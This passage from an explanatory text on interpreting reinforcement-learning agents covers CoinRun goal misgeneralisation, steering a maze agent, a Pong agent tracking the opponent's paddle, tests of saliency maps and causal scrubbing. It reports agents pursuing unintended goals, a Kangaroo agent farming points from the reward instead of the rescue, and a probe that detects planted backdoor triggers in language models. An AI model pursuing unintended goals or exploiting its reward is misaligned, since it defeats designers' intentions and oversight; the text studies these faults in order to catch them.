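| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made buzzsaw failures 34 times as common and left the other failures about the same. The second also increased failures from right-moving enemies, probably because enemies can turn around. These results strongly support the labels, since the researchers correctly predicted which failures would increase.

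In the last row, where the buzzsaws were really invisible, the agent ran into them in 32.20% of levels. Removing the feature caused only about 39% of the increase that true invisibility did, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure raised that share to about 50% before it began to damage the agent's other abilities. An engineer who found a pedestrian feature in the van's network could make the same comparison by removing the feature in one simulation and the pedestrians' images in another. Without that comparison, the engineer might mistake a large effect from the edit for a complete explanation.

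### The diversity hypothesis

Another network, trained on only 100 levels, had features that were much harder to interpret. Its value estimate rose smoothly during each level, as if it had memorised how long was left, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. This led to the *diversity hypothesis*, that a network usually develops readable features for an aspect of its environment if training varies that aspect enough, and usually doesn't otherwise. A network trained on few levels can succeed by using details peculiar to them, but training on many levels requires detectors that work on any level. The readable layer represents objects, whose arrangement varies between CoinRun levels. The game's visual patterns and rules vary little, which might explain why the earlier and later layers were hard to read.

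To test the idea, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then independently judged how many of each network's features were interpretable. These are the averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
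| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so their training results gave no hint of these differences.

The judgements were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Both could partly guess the number of levels from how smooth the value estimate was, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. They regarded the hypothesis as far from proven. They also tried to make the network's low-level features readable by retraining it with randomly generated artwork, but this had no noticeable effect.

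Even 100,000 levels lacked one kind of diversity, because the coin was at the right-hand end in every one of them.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained CoinRun agents in the usual way and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged hazards competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in situations unlike its training but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. The agents were rewarded only for getting the coin, so the reward was not at fault. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than an ordinary loss of ability, such as an agent getting stuck because the level looks unfamiliar, because a capable agent with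 the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

To make "pursues a goal" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

$p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the trajectory if the agent is pursuing some reward $R$, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability if the agent follows some fixed rule $d$ without any goal, such as turning left at every wall. Each is averaged over the possible rewards or rules, with weights $\eta$ for how plausible each was beforehand. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new situation is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. On a small grid, the calculated probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 99.99% for paths that led straight to where the goal used to be, and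 6.7% for paths that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so the conclusion about CoinRun relies on observing the agents' behaviour.

The success rate alone can wrongly suggest that an agent is partly successful. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* in the same way, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. Avoiding hazards could explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points, and recordings showed the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

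Langosco and colleagues then examined the value function. On 950 images from different stages of levels, its estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and adding or removing the coin had no discernible effect on it. They also built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The value estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, yet in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. The value function had learned to favour the wall, but the policy had learned to go right. The 2020 analysis had examined mainly the value function, and an engineer who examined only that would have been wrong about what the policy does.

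Agents missed the coin much less often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

### Did the first analysis get the coin wrong?

Langosco's team had trained a different network from the one published in 2020, using a larger design, a tenth as many training steps and a newer version of the game. To check whether these differences mattered, members of the team ran the 2020 network on levels with moved coins. It also ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. The network whose features and failures the 2020 researchers had carefully explained therefore already had the fault.

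The team also repeated the attribution analysis with the coin moved. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. Instead of one clear coin feature, the analysis found several features that mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

The lead researcher of the 2020 analysis agreed that the agent was heading for the end of the level but saw several problems with this follow-up. The network had been trained on the original version of the game, which shows the agent's speed in two small squares in the corner of the image. The newer version lacks these squares, so the coin's position was not the only unfamiliar thing about the test images. The follow-up had also used the moved-coin levels both to choose the features and to measure their credit, so the method might have missed a coin feature that survived with only a little credit. Choosing the features on normal levels and measuring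 them on the altered ones would have avoided this.

Even a real fall in the coin's credit could mean either that the coin feature is less active when the coin is somewhere else or that the later layers use it less. The feature labels can also mislead, because the example images show only the cases that activate a feature most. Coins can fill those images even if they contribute little to the feature overall.

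It is therefore still unclear whether the network has a coin detector that the policy ignores or a detector for something like "a coin beside a wall". The original findings are compatible with both. The background shape that the network misidentified as a coin was also beside a wall, which might hint at the second explanation, but one case isn't enough to tell.

### Features that always appear together

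The 2020 researchers had noticed the underlying difficulty. In their toy example, the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, where the coin and a long wall always appear together. A network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same effect. The table lists two more possibilities.

| Network | Points for the coin | Points for the wall | Both in view | Only the coin | Only the wall |
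|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

In training, the coin and the wall are either both in view or both out of view. The four networks give the same estimates in every training level, so ordinary training and testing cannot distinguish them. Which one training produces depends on the network's design and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn unintended goals that are simpler than the intended one or that provide more frequent feedback.

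Researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This outcome can look arbitrary, because the reward had not favoured colour over shape.

Looking inside should help, because the four networks in the table have different weights. But to interpret those weights, an engineer has to know which input is the coin detector and which is the wall detector. Labels based on training images have the same problem, because those images may not distinguish the two detectors. An engineer would reasonably label a channel "coin" even if it got 20% of its activation from the coin and 80% from the wall, because it would be active in the same training images as a pure coin detector, and all of those images contain a coin.

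To separate the two, an engineer has to show the network an image in which the coin is away from the wall. This can take much less work than a full test, because one edited image is enough to show whether the channel follows the coin, and the engineer doesn't have to wait for the agent to reach such a situation. But the engineer still has to think of moving the coin. Similarly, the network of the van that stops at white lines instead of stop signs may well contain a feature that somebody has labelled "stop sign", and only a picture of a sign without a line would test that label.

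### An agent in a maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, with the cheese always in or near the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks, which has 3.5 million weights and was trained with the cheese in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner, so neither a goal of reaching the cheese nor a goal of reaching the corner predicts its behaviour well.

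They first tried to predict its choice without opening the network. In most mazes there is a *decision square*, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner part. Across about 5,000 such mazes the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model did better, with 82.4% accuracy, using three measurements:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
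- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese

This reduced the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the model accounted for the number of steps. If two pieces of cheese were the same number of steps away, the agent was more likely to go for the one closer in the picture, even with a wall in between.

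The researchers next looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, and in 11 of them the high values seemed to follow the cheese. To test this, they ran the network on a second maze and copied the values of those 11 channels into its run on the first. If these channels carry only the position of the cheese, the copying should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should often change the agent's choice when it isn't.

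Over 200 mazes, copying the cheese channels' values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 11% is the control, and since it is above zero, the channels must also carry some other information. The 40% is harder to interpret because the agent often ignores the cheese and two cheese positions can require the same next step, so even a perfect set of cheese channels would score well below 100%.

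Mini and colleagues could also steer the agent. They set a single activation in one channel to +5.5, at the point on the grid that corresponded to a chosen square. There are 32,768 activations in the layer, and changing this one often sent the agent towards the chosen square and past the real cheese. It worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. To measure the effect, they took the probability of each correct step along the direct path to a square and calculated the geometric mean:

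$$(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average per-step score over all squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At these scores, the agent would walk straight to a square ten steps away 1.3% of the time with the one-channel edit and 2.6% with the eleven-channel edit, although it might still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit. As with the buzzsaws, the network must have other ways of locating the cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

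In a second set of edits, each worked in only one direction. The researchers recorded how the layer's activations differed with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. So an engineer who finds an edit that strengthens a dangerous behaviour cannot assume that the reverse edit will weaken it.

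The researchers chose this network because it had a known fault, which moving the cheese had been enough to reveal. Their work inside the network then located one of the agent's goals and provided evidence that the network pursues more than one, depending on the maze.

Later research on a related game suggests that a goal may not have its own channels. The agent had to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order. The same channels were active for all three keys, and their overall level of activation indicated which key came next. In a test maze where the agent could reach any key directly, it took the blue key first in 93% of trials. After the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it took the green key first in 94%. The result comes from a single small network, but an engineer searching that network for a green-key channel would have found none, and could have wrongly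 concluded that the agent had no tendency to go for the green key.

### Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The agent controls one paddle and a simple program controls the other. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that make decisions in stages people can read. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions. The second calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. The third stage chooses the action, and the researchers converted this stage into a decision tree, a type of model covered in a later section.

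Following one decision through the tree showed that the agent was comparing the heights of its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignoring the ball. The opponent's program follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of play by a random agent, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%, so either one accounts for about 99% of the variation in the other. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal.

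Ordinary deep networks had the same weakness. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while it continued to play, the scores of both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a decision, had looked reasonable for the deep networks because they marked the ball and both paddles.

This test alone leaves some doubt, because a screen with a missing paddle is unfamiliar and a network might fail for that reason. The researchers therefore also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after returning the ball. The screen still looks normal, but the opponent's paddle no longer lines up with the ball. They concluded from the two versions that the importance maps were misleading about what the agents relied on.

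Removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent fixed the fault. The agent could then play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. In the normal game, the repaired agents averaged 17.5 and the faulty ones 17.2, a difference well within the margin of error, so nobody could have found the fault by comparing those scores. Both beat the human score of 14.6.

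The trees also exposed a different kind of problem in the game Kangaroo. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but the agent stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys. The fault was in the reward, since punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue, so this isn't a case of goal misgeneralisation.

Soligo and colleagues found the Pong fault again with the method from the previous section, which penalises long connections. Their policy's six inputs were the heights of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. A version with only 37 of the original 435 parameters could still win every game, and a drawing of such a network is simple enough to show a strong connection from the opponent's paddle. Agents retrained without that input could still win every game, although at some settings the results varied more between training runs.

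This is less of a discovery than the first one because Soligo and colleagues already knew of the earlier finding. They also didn't test their original agent against an opponent that moved differently. A strong connection makes it likely that the agent depends on the opponent's position, but only such a test would show how much worse the agent plays when it can't rely on that position.

Removing an input guarantees that a policy can't use it directly, but doesn't rule out indirect effects. The retrained agents still learned only from this opponent's shots, and they may depend on regularities in them. Removing an input is also much easier when the policy receives a list of objects than when it receives a camera image. The van's engineers can't delete white lines from its input, because the lines are pixels in the same image as the stop sign.

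### Finding the variation that matters

In all three games, the decisive evidence came from a change that separated two things that had always occurred together in training. *HackAtari* (2024) makes such changes easier to try by providing 50 variations on 16 Atari games, including the altered versions of Pong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) adds variations that are mostly simplifications, such as removing the dangerous monkeys and coconuts from a game. People's scores don't drop in these versions, so if an agent's score does, the agent probably relied on something in the original that the task didn't require. These libraries can test only for coincidences that someone has already thought of.

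Armstrong and colleagues tried using an algorithm to find ambiguity in what a reward was for. Their CoinRun agent first explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward. The algorithm compared images from these levels with rewarded images from training and produced two guesses about what the reward had been for, which corresponded to reaching the end of the level and getting the coin. A person looked at one image for each guess and picked the right one. After more training on that guess, the agent collected 71.70% of the moved coins, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued both guesses, without a person choosing between them, collected 65.42%. The result is hard to check because the algorithm, which belongs to a company that employs some of the researchers, isn't public. The algorithm also can't be used until someone has images that distinguish the two goals.

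*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) provides the clearest case for reading a policy before deployment. An agent learned to cross a small grid on which the goal and the lava were always in the same places. Its policy was a decision tree from the start, and reading the tree revealed the misgeneralised goal without specially designed test cases. After retraining on grids with random layouts, the agent solved them and its tree was still readable. But the environment is a standard test for this kind of fault, so the researchers knew what might be wrong. Few policies for real tasks would also fit into a tree that small.

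Another approach is to change what training optimises. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, which makes rare situations count for little. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in one level out of 10,000 and is worth 10 points. An agent that always heads for the wall then loses at most 0.001 points per level on average, and training may never correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that average-reward training is open to goal misgeneralisation if such levels are rare enough. It proposes training on *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent actually gets. In a simplified form, the aim is

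$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\ell}\;\big[V^{*}(\ell)-V^{\pi}(\ell)\big]$$

where $V^{*}(\ell)$ is the best expected reward in level $\ell$ and $V^{\pi}(\ell)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$. An agent that runs past the coin has a regret of nearly 10 in a level where the coin is out of its way, however rare that level is, so this objective pushes training to correct it. The paper proves that a policy which comes close to this minimum is robust to goal misgeneralisation. The levels still have to exist, however. If the designers' level generator always puts the coin against the wall, an agent that heads for the wall has no regret in any level, and the method has nothing to correct.

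## How can a true partial explanation be told from a misleading one?

The importance maps for the Pong agents looked reasonable but did not show that the agents would fail without the opponent's paddle to follow. A safety engineer needs tests that a misleading explanation would fail. The right test depends on whether the claim is that a network contains some information, that it uses the information, or that a particular mechanism accounts for the behaviour.

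### How researchers make saliency maps

Importance maps are usually called *saliency maps*. One way to make them is to disturb a small part of the image and measure how much the network's output changes. The method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) blurs one patch at a time and compares the network's scores for the possible actions before and after:

$$S(i,j)=\tfrac12\sum_a\big(u_a(I)-u_a(I'_{ij})\big)^2$$

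Here $u_a(I)$ is the score of action $a$ on the original image $I$, and $I'_{ij}$ is that image blurred around pixel $(i,j)$. Suppose the van's network gives "brake" a score of 3 and "keep going" a score of 1. If blurring the cyclist changes the scores to 1 and 2, the saliency there is $\tfrac12(2^2+1^2)=2.5$. If blurring a patch of sky only lowers "brake" to 2.9, the saliency there is 0.005. The map is therefore bright at the cyclist and dark in the sky. To save computing time, the 2017 method calculates saliency only for every fifth pixel in each direction. It makes a second map for the value function in the same way.

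Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel, or paint over whole objects in the background colour. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give very different maps for the same decision, and that some maps hardly depend on the network's weights. An engineer can check for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones. If the map stays the same, it can't show what the network learned.

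### Testing the maps by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend specifying which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow, so that an experiment can prove the claim wrong.

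They tested three such claims using versions of Atari games in which researchers can move any object. The game then redraws the screen, so the network receives a picture that follows the game's rules, unlike a picture with a blurred patch.

The best-known claim is that agents playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, aim at tunnels through the wall. Agents often open a tunnel and send the ball through it, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. If the maps highlight it because the agent is aiming there, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the highlight became fainter when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. This undermines the map as evidence of aiming, but the researchers didn't measure where the agent then hit the ball,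 so it may still aim at tunnels in some positions.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent then earned less reward, usually because it died early, while the score's saliency over time stayed close to its original pattern. The saliency map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but it looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly.

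The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach. In 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies showed this pattern weakly but with statistical clarity (a correlation of −0.28 between distance and saliency), and another showed a weaker correlation in the opposite direction. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.04. Someone who expected the pattern could easily have found it by watching the enemy with the −0.28 correlation.

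Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still use the maps mainly for exploration when studying deep reinforcement learning agents. According to *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), the underlying difficulty is that nobody knows a deep network's true reason for a decision, so there is nothing to compare the map with. The paper proposes testing explanation methods on a simulated Atari console whose workings are fully known.

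### Three claims and their tests

| Claim about the van | Test | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The network contains information about cyclists | Train a probe to read it from the activations | The probe does no better than one trained on a random network |
| The network uses this information to brake | Remove or replace the information and compare the braking | Braking stays the same, and no backup explains why |
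| This mechanism accounts for the braking | Disable everything else and measure how much braking is left | Most of the braking disappears |

A probe can do well without revealing much about the network. Suppose a probe detects cyclists with 92% accuracy, but all the cyclists in the recordings were on a few streets. The probe may be recognising the streets instead. To see how much a probe can memorise, an engineer can give each street a random label and train an identical probe to predict the labels. If this control probe reaches 80%, the original probe's *selectivity*, the difference between the two accuracies, is only 12 percentage points. Even a highly selective probe establishes only that the information is present. It may be left over from an earlier calculation, and later layers may never use it. A failed probe doesn't prove the information is absent, because the network may store it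 in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

Interventions can test whether the network uses the information, as the edits to the Sokoban agent's channels did. Barez and colleagues define two scores for a set of components $S$. Let $M$ be the average performance of the intact network, $M_{-S}$ its performance with $S$ disabled, and $M_{S}$ its performance with everything except $S$ disabled:

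$$\text{necessity}=1-\frac{M_{-S}}{M}\qquad\text{sufficiency}=\frac{M_{S}}{M}$$

Suppose the van brakes for 98% of pedestrians. With its three pedestrian channels disabled it brakes for 49%, and with only those channels working it brakes for 73.5%. The channels' necessity is 0.5, because disabling them removes half of the braking, and their sufficiency is 0.75, because they can produce three quarters of it by themselves. The rest of the network can produce half of it. Unless the edits cause braking that didn't happen before, these shares must overlap, so at least a quarter of the original braking can be produced by either the channels or the rest of the network alone.

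Barez and colleagues write that circuits are seldom small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. They recommend comparing each score with the score of an equal number of randomly chosen components. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns similar standards into statistical tests, including one for whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts.

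Another of their measures, *specificity*, is the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the effects on all the behaviours tested. For the edit that removed the CoinRun agent's buzzsaw feature, the published failure rates give a specificity of 0.99, because almost nothing else changed. But the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers hadn't found, so high specificity is no evidence that an explanation is complete.

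### How interventions can mislead

Setting a channel to zero can create activity that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a channel in the van's network stays near 5, whatever is on the road. The neuron that triggers braking adds this value to a pedestrian signal, subtracts 5, and passes the result through a ReLU. With a pedestrian signal of 3, the result is 5 + 3 − 5 = 3, and the van brakes. If an engineer sets the channel to zero, the result is 0 + 3 − 5 = −2, which the ReLU turns into zero, and the van doesn't brake. The engineer might conclude that the channel detects pedestrians, although it carries no information about them.

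Using the channel's average value would avoid this mistake, but an average can also be a value that the later layers have never received. For example, if another channel is 0 at a green light and 10 at a red one, its average may be 5.

Tests of saliency maps have the same weakness. A common one deletes the highlighted pixels and measures how quickly the output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that filling the gaps with a fixed value can distort the result, and that the size of the deleted patches also affects it. A large change may mean the pixels were important, or only that the network was never trained on images with grey squares.

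Backup mechanisms cause the opposite error. When one part of a network is disabled, other parts can compensate, which researchers call the *hydra effect*. An engineer who disables the van's pedestrian channels and finds that it still brakes might conclude that the channels play no role. Testing them with the rest of the network disabled would show that they can cause braking. Backups also make a dangerous behaviour harder to remove, because disabling one mechanism may leave another that produces it.

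Hand-picked examples can make an unreliable explanation look good. If an explanation is correct for 60% of a van's braking decisions, an engineer who looks through 50 of them will find about 30 that fit and could present only those. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting failures as well as *coverage*, the share of inputs on which an intervention has at least some minimum effect. They also recommend repeating the analysis with different random seeds and settings to check that the finding doesn't depend on them.

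### Resampling and causal scrubbing

A better way to remove information is *resampling*, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input chosen at random. The new value is realistic for that component but carries no information about the current situation. In the van example, the constant channel would receive another value near 5, and the van would still brake. The light channel would receive 0 or 10, never 5.

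Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) extends this to testing a whole explanation at once. Suppose an engineer thinks that part A of the van's network registers whether a pedestrian is within ten metres, that part B registers whether the light is red, and that the van brakes if either is true. Part C, which responds to shop signs, shouldn't matter. In the current frame a pedestrian is six metres away and the light is green. If the explanation is right, the following swaps should leave the van braking:

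- part A's activity, with its activity on any other frame that has a pedestrian within ten metres, even one at three metres in the rain
- part B's activity, with its activity on any other frame without a red light
- part C's activity, with its activity on any frame at all

The method makes all the swaps together, using different frames, and works back through the earlier layers in the same way. It then measures how much of the network's performance remains, where 100% is the performance of the intact network and 0% is what it would score if the correct answers were shuffled.

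Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the method on two small transformers. One checked whether every opening bracket in a sequence had a matching closing bracket. The basic explanation of its output kept 88% of the performance when combined with details of how one part worked, and 84% when combined with details of another. With all the details included, the figure fell to 72%, so parts of the explanation were wrong or missing. The other was a language model that continues repeated sequences of words. A simple explanation kept only 35% of its performance, and a revised one kept 86%.

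Part of this improvement came from allowing information to take more routes through the network, which rules out some of the swaps. An explanation that ruled out every swap would score 100% without explaining anything, so the score is informative only when considered together with how specific the explanation is.

False explanations can also pass the test. If two features always occur together in the data, every swap preserves both, so the test can't distinguish a coin detector from a wall detector on ordinary CoinRun levels. An explanation can even score better by leaving out a mechanism that suppresses a behaviour. Suppose the van brakes for human shapes, and a second mechanism cancels the braking for people on posters but also slightly weakens it for real pedestrians. On frames with real pedestrians, an explanation that omits the second mechanism may appear to account for all the braking.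 The engineer would then be unaware of a mechanism that can stop the van from braking for a person.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research within a few months. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy examples, and thinks researchers should judge methods that use a network's internals by how well they perform practical tasks. A reply points out that explanations of some toy networks held up well under the test.

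### Changing the environment instead of the network

Engineers can also test an explanation without looking inside the network, by changing the agent's surroundings. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues did this with small grid worlds in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021). In one, agents walked down a corridor and turned left or right to reach a reward pill. One agent had trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated which side the pill was on. Another had trained with every combination of floor type and pill position.

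When the pill was on the left, both agents went left 99.6% of the time. The researchers then chose the pill's position independently of the floor. With the pill on the left, the second agent still went left 99.6% of the time, but the first did so only 53.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected of an agent that ignored the pill and followed the floor. When the researchers changed the floor instead, the first agent's choice followed it about 99% of the time.

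In statistics, the first figure is a *conditional* probability and the second an *interventional* one:

$$P(\text{left}\mid \text{pill left})=0.996\qquad P\big(\text{left}\mid do(\text{pill left})\big)=0.536$$

The *do* means that somebody placed the pill there, which breaks its usual link with the floor. This test follows the same logic as the altered Pong games, and also measures how far the agent depends on the coincidence. Déletang and colleagues point out that moving the pill reveals that something is wrong, but identifying the floor as the cause can be much harder.

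In another experiment, an agent passed over a tile that showed which way to turn at the end of a wide corridor. An agent whose network had no memory still turned the right way about 98% of the time, because it walked along the wall on the correct side and used its position as a reminder. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, its success rate fell to 10.7% for one direction and 0.4% for the other. An agent with memory scored 99.6% after the same push. An engineer who searched only the first agent's network for the stored direction would not have found it, because the agent stored it in its position in the corridor. A complete explanation of a policy may therefore have to include the agent's surroundings.

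Atrey and colleagues warn that these experiments can also involve *fat-hand* interventions, which unintentionally change something else that matters. For example, moving the van to test its response to a cyclist might also hide a traffic light. Even a clean experiment identifies only what influences the behaviour, not the mechanism inside the network.

### Wrong exactly where it matters

These scores are all averages, which can hide complete failure in rare situations. In a third experiment by Déletang and colleagues, an agent collected 96.5% of the rewards in its usual test, where the reward was always in the south of a room. When they moved the reward, the agent collected 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north.

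Dangerous situations are often much rarer than a reward in the north. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the van's action in 99.9% of states, and 1 state in 10,000 is hazardous. In a million states, the explanation is wrong in 1,000 and only 100 are hazardous. It could be wrong in all 100 and still have its score of 99.9%. In general, if $e$ is the overall error rate and $h$ the share of hazardous states, the overall score guarantees only that

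$$\text{accuracy in hazardous states}\;\ge\;1-\frac{e}{h}$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $h = 0.0001$, the right-hand side is −9, so there is no guarantee. To guarantee 90% accuracy in hazardous states, the explanation would have to be correct in 99.999% of all states.

An explanation based on ordinary driving may leave out a mechanism that becomes active only in emergencies. This is a reason to worry that the errors will occur in hazardous situations, though they need not.

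The remedy is to test hazardous states separately. If 3,000 independent hazardous states produced no errors, the rule used earlier for clean test drives would put the error rate in such states below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Collecting that many from ordinary driving would take about 30 million states, but a simulator can generate them directly. Successive moments of one near-collision aren't independent, and the result covers only the kinds of hazard that someone thought to simulate.

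### False confidence

Barez and colleagues call false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of this kind of research. In their hypothetical example, a team reports finding no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a network's computations, although such a circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend stating the coverage in the claim, for example by saying that no such circuit was found among the top 10% of connections by attribution score. This wording is more important because people tend to trust explanations too much, as a later section discusses.

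Even careful work can need correcting. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of how small networks learn group operations, a type of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team found both incomplete and offered a broader one. Barez and colleagues conclude that a tested explanation is the best one the current evidence supports, but may not be the only one that fits that evidence.

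Barez and colleagues also present the opposing argument that waiting for complete understanding may be impractical and would delay useful systems. On this view, partial understanding combined with strong safeguards may be enough for general services, though high-stakes uses may need more. Some tasks also need only a modest claim. In a 2024 experiment, researchers used a simple probe on language models that other researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Given one input with the trigger and one without, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. A monitor can use such a probe without anyone knowing how the misbehaviour works, although accidental faults may be harder to detect than planted ones.

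A simple calculation shows how much a clean but partial search is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the van's network contains a certain fault, that the fault is equally likely to be anywhere in it, and that engineers would certainly find it in any part they examined. If they examine 30% of the network and find nothing, the chance that the fault exists is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.70}{0.10\times0.70+0.90}\approx 7.2\%$$

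This is lower than 10%, so the search helped, but a report that called the network free of the fault would be badly misleading. If the researchers had examined 90% of the network, the chance that it had the fault would be about 1.1%. Real searches give less assurance than this because they miss things, and because faults may be most likely to go unnoticed in the parts that are hardest to read. By contrast, confirming that the Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle gave the researchers a reason to retrain them, however much of the networks remained unexplained.

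## Can a policy be replaced by a simpler one that people can check?

Engineers who can't explain the van's network could replace it with a *surrogate policy*, a simpler, more readable model trained to imitate the network. Training one is called *policy extraction*. The surrogate is often a *decision tree*, which applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an action. A small tree might first test whether a cyclist is within 10 metres. If so, the van brakes. If not, the tree tests whether the speed is above 30 km/h, and the van either slows down or keeps going. Each test and each final action is a *node*, so this tree has five nodes.

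Researchers have extracted decision trees that perform well from learned policies for several games and simulated machines, and have proved some of these trees safe in a limited sense. These proofs apply to a system only if the tree controls it in place of the original policy.

### How VIPER builds a tree

The obvious method, fitting a tree to recordings of the network's own trips, works badly because the tree's small mistakes can take it to states the network never visited. If the tree drifts towards the kerb, for example, the recordings don't show how to recover. An older algorithm, DAGGER, lets the tree drive and records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.

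Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a way to concentrate on the mistakes that matter most. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

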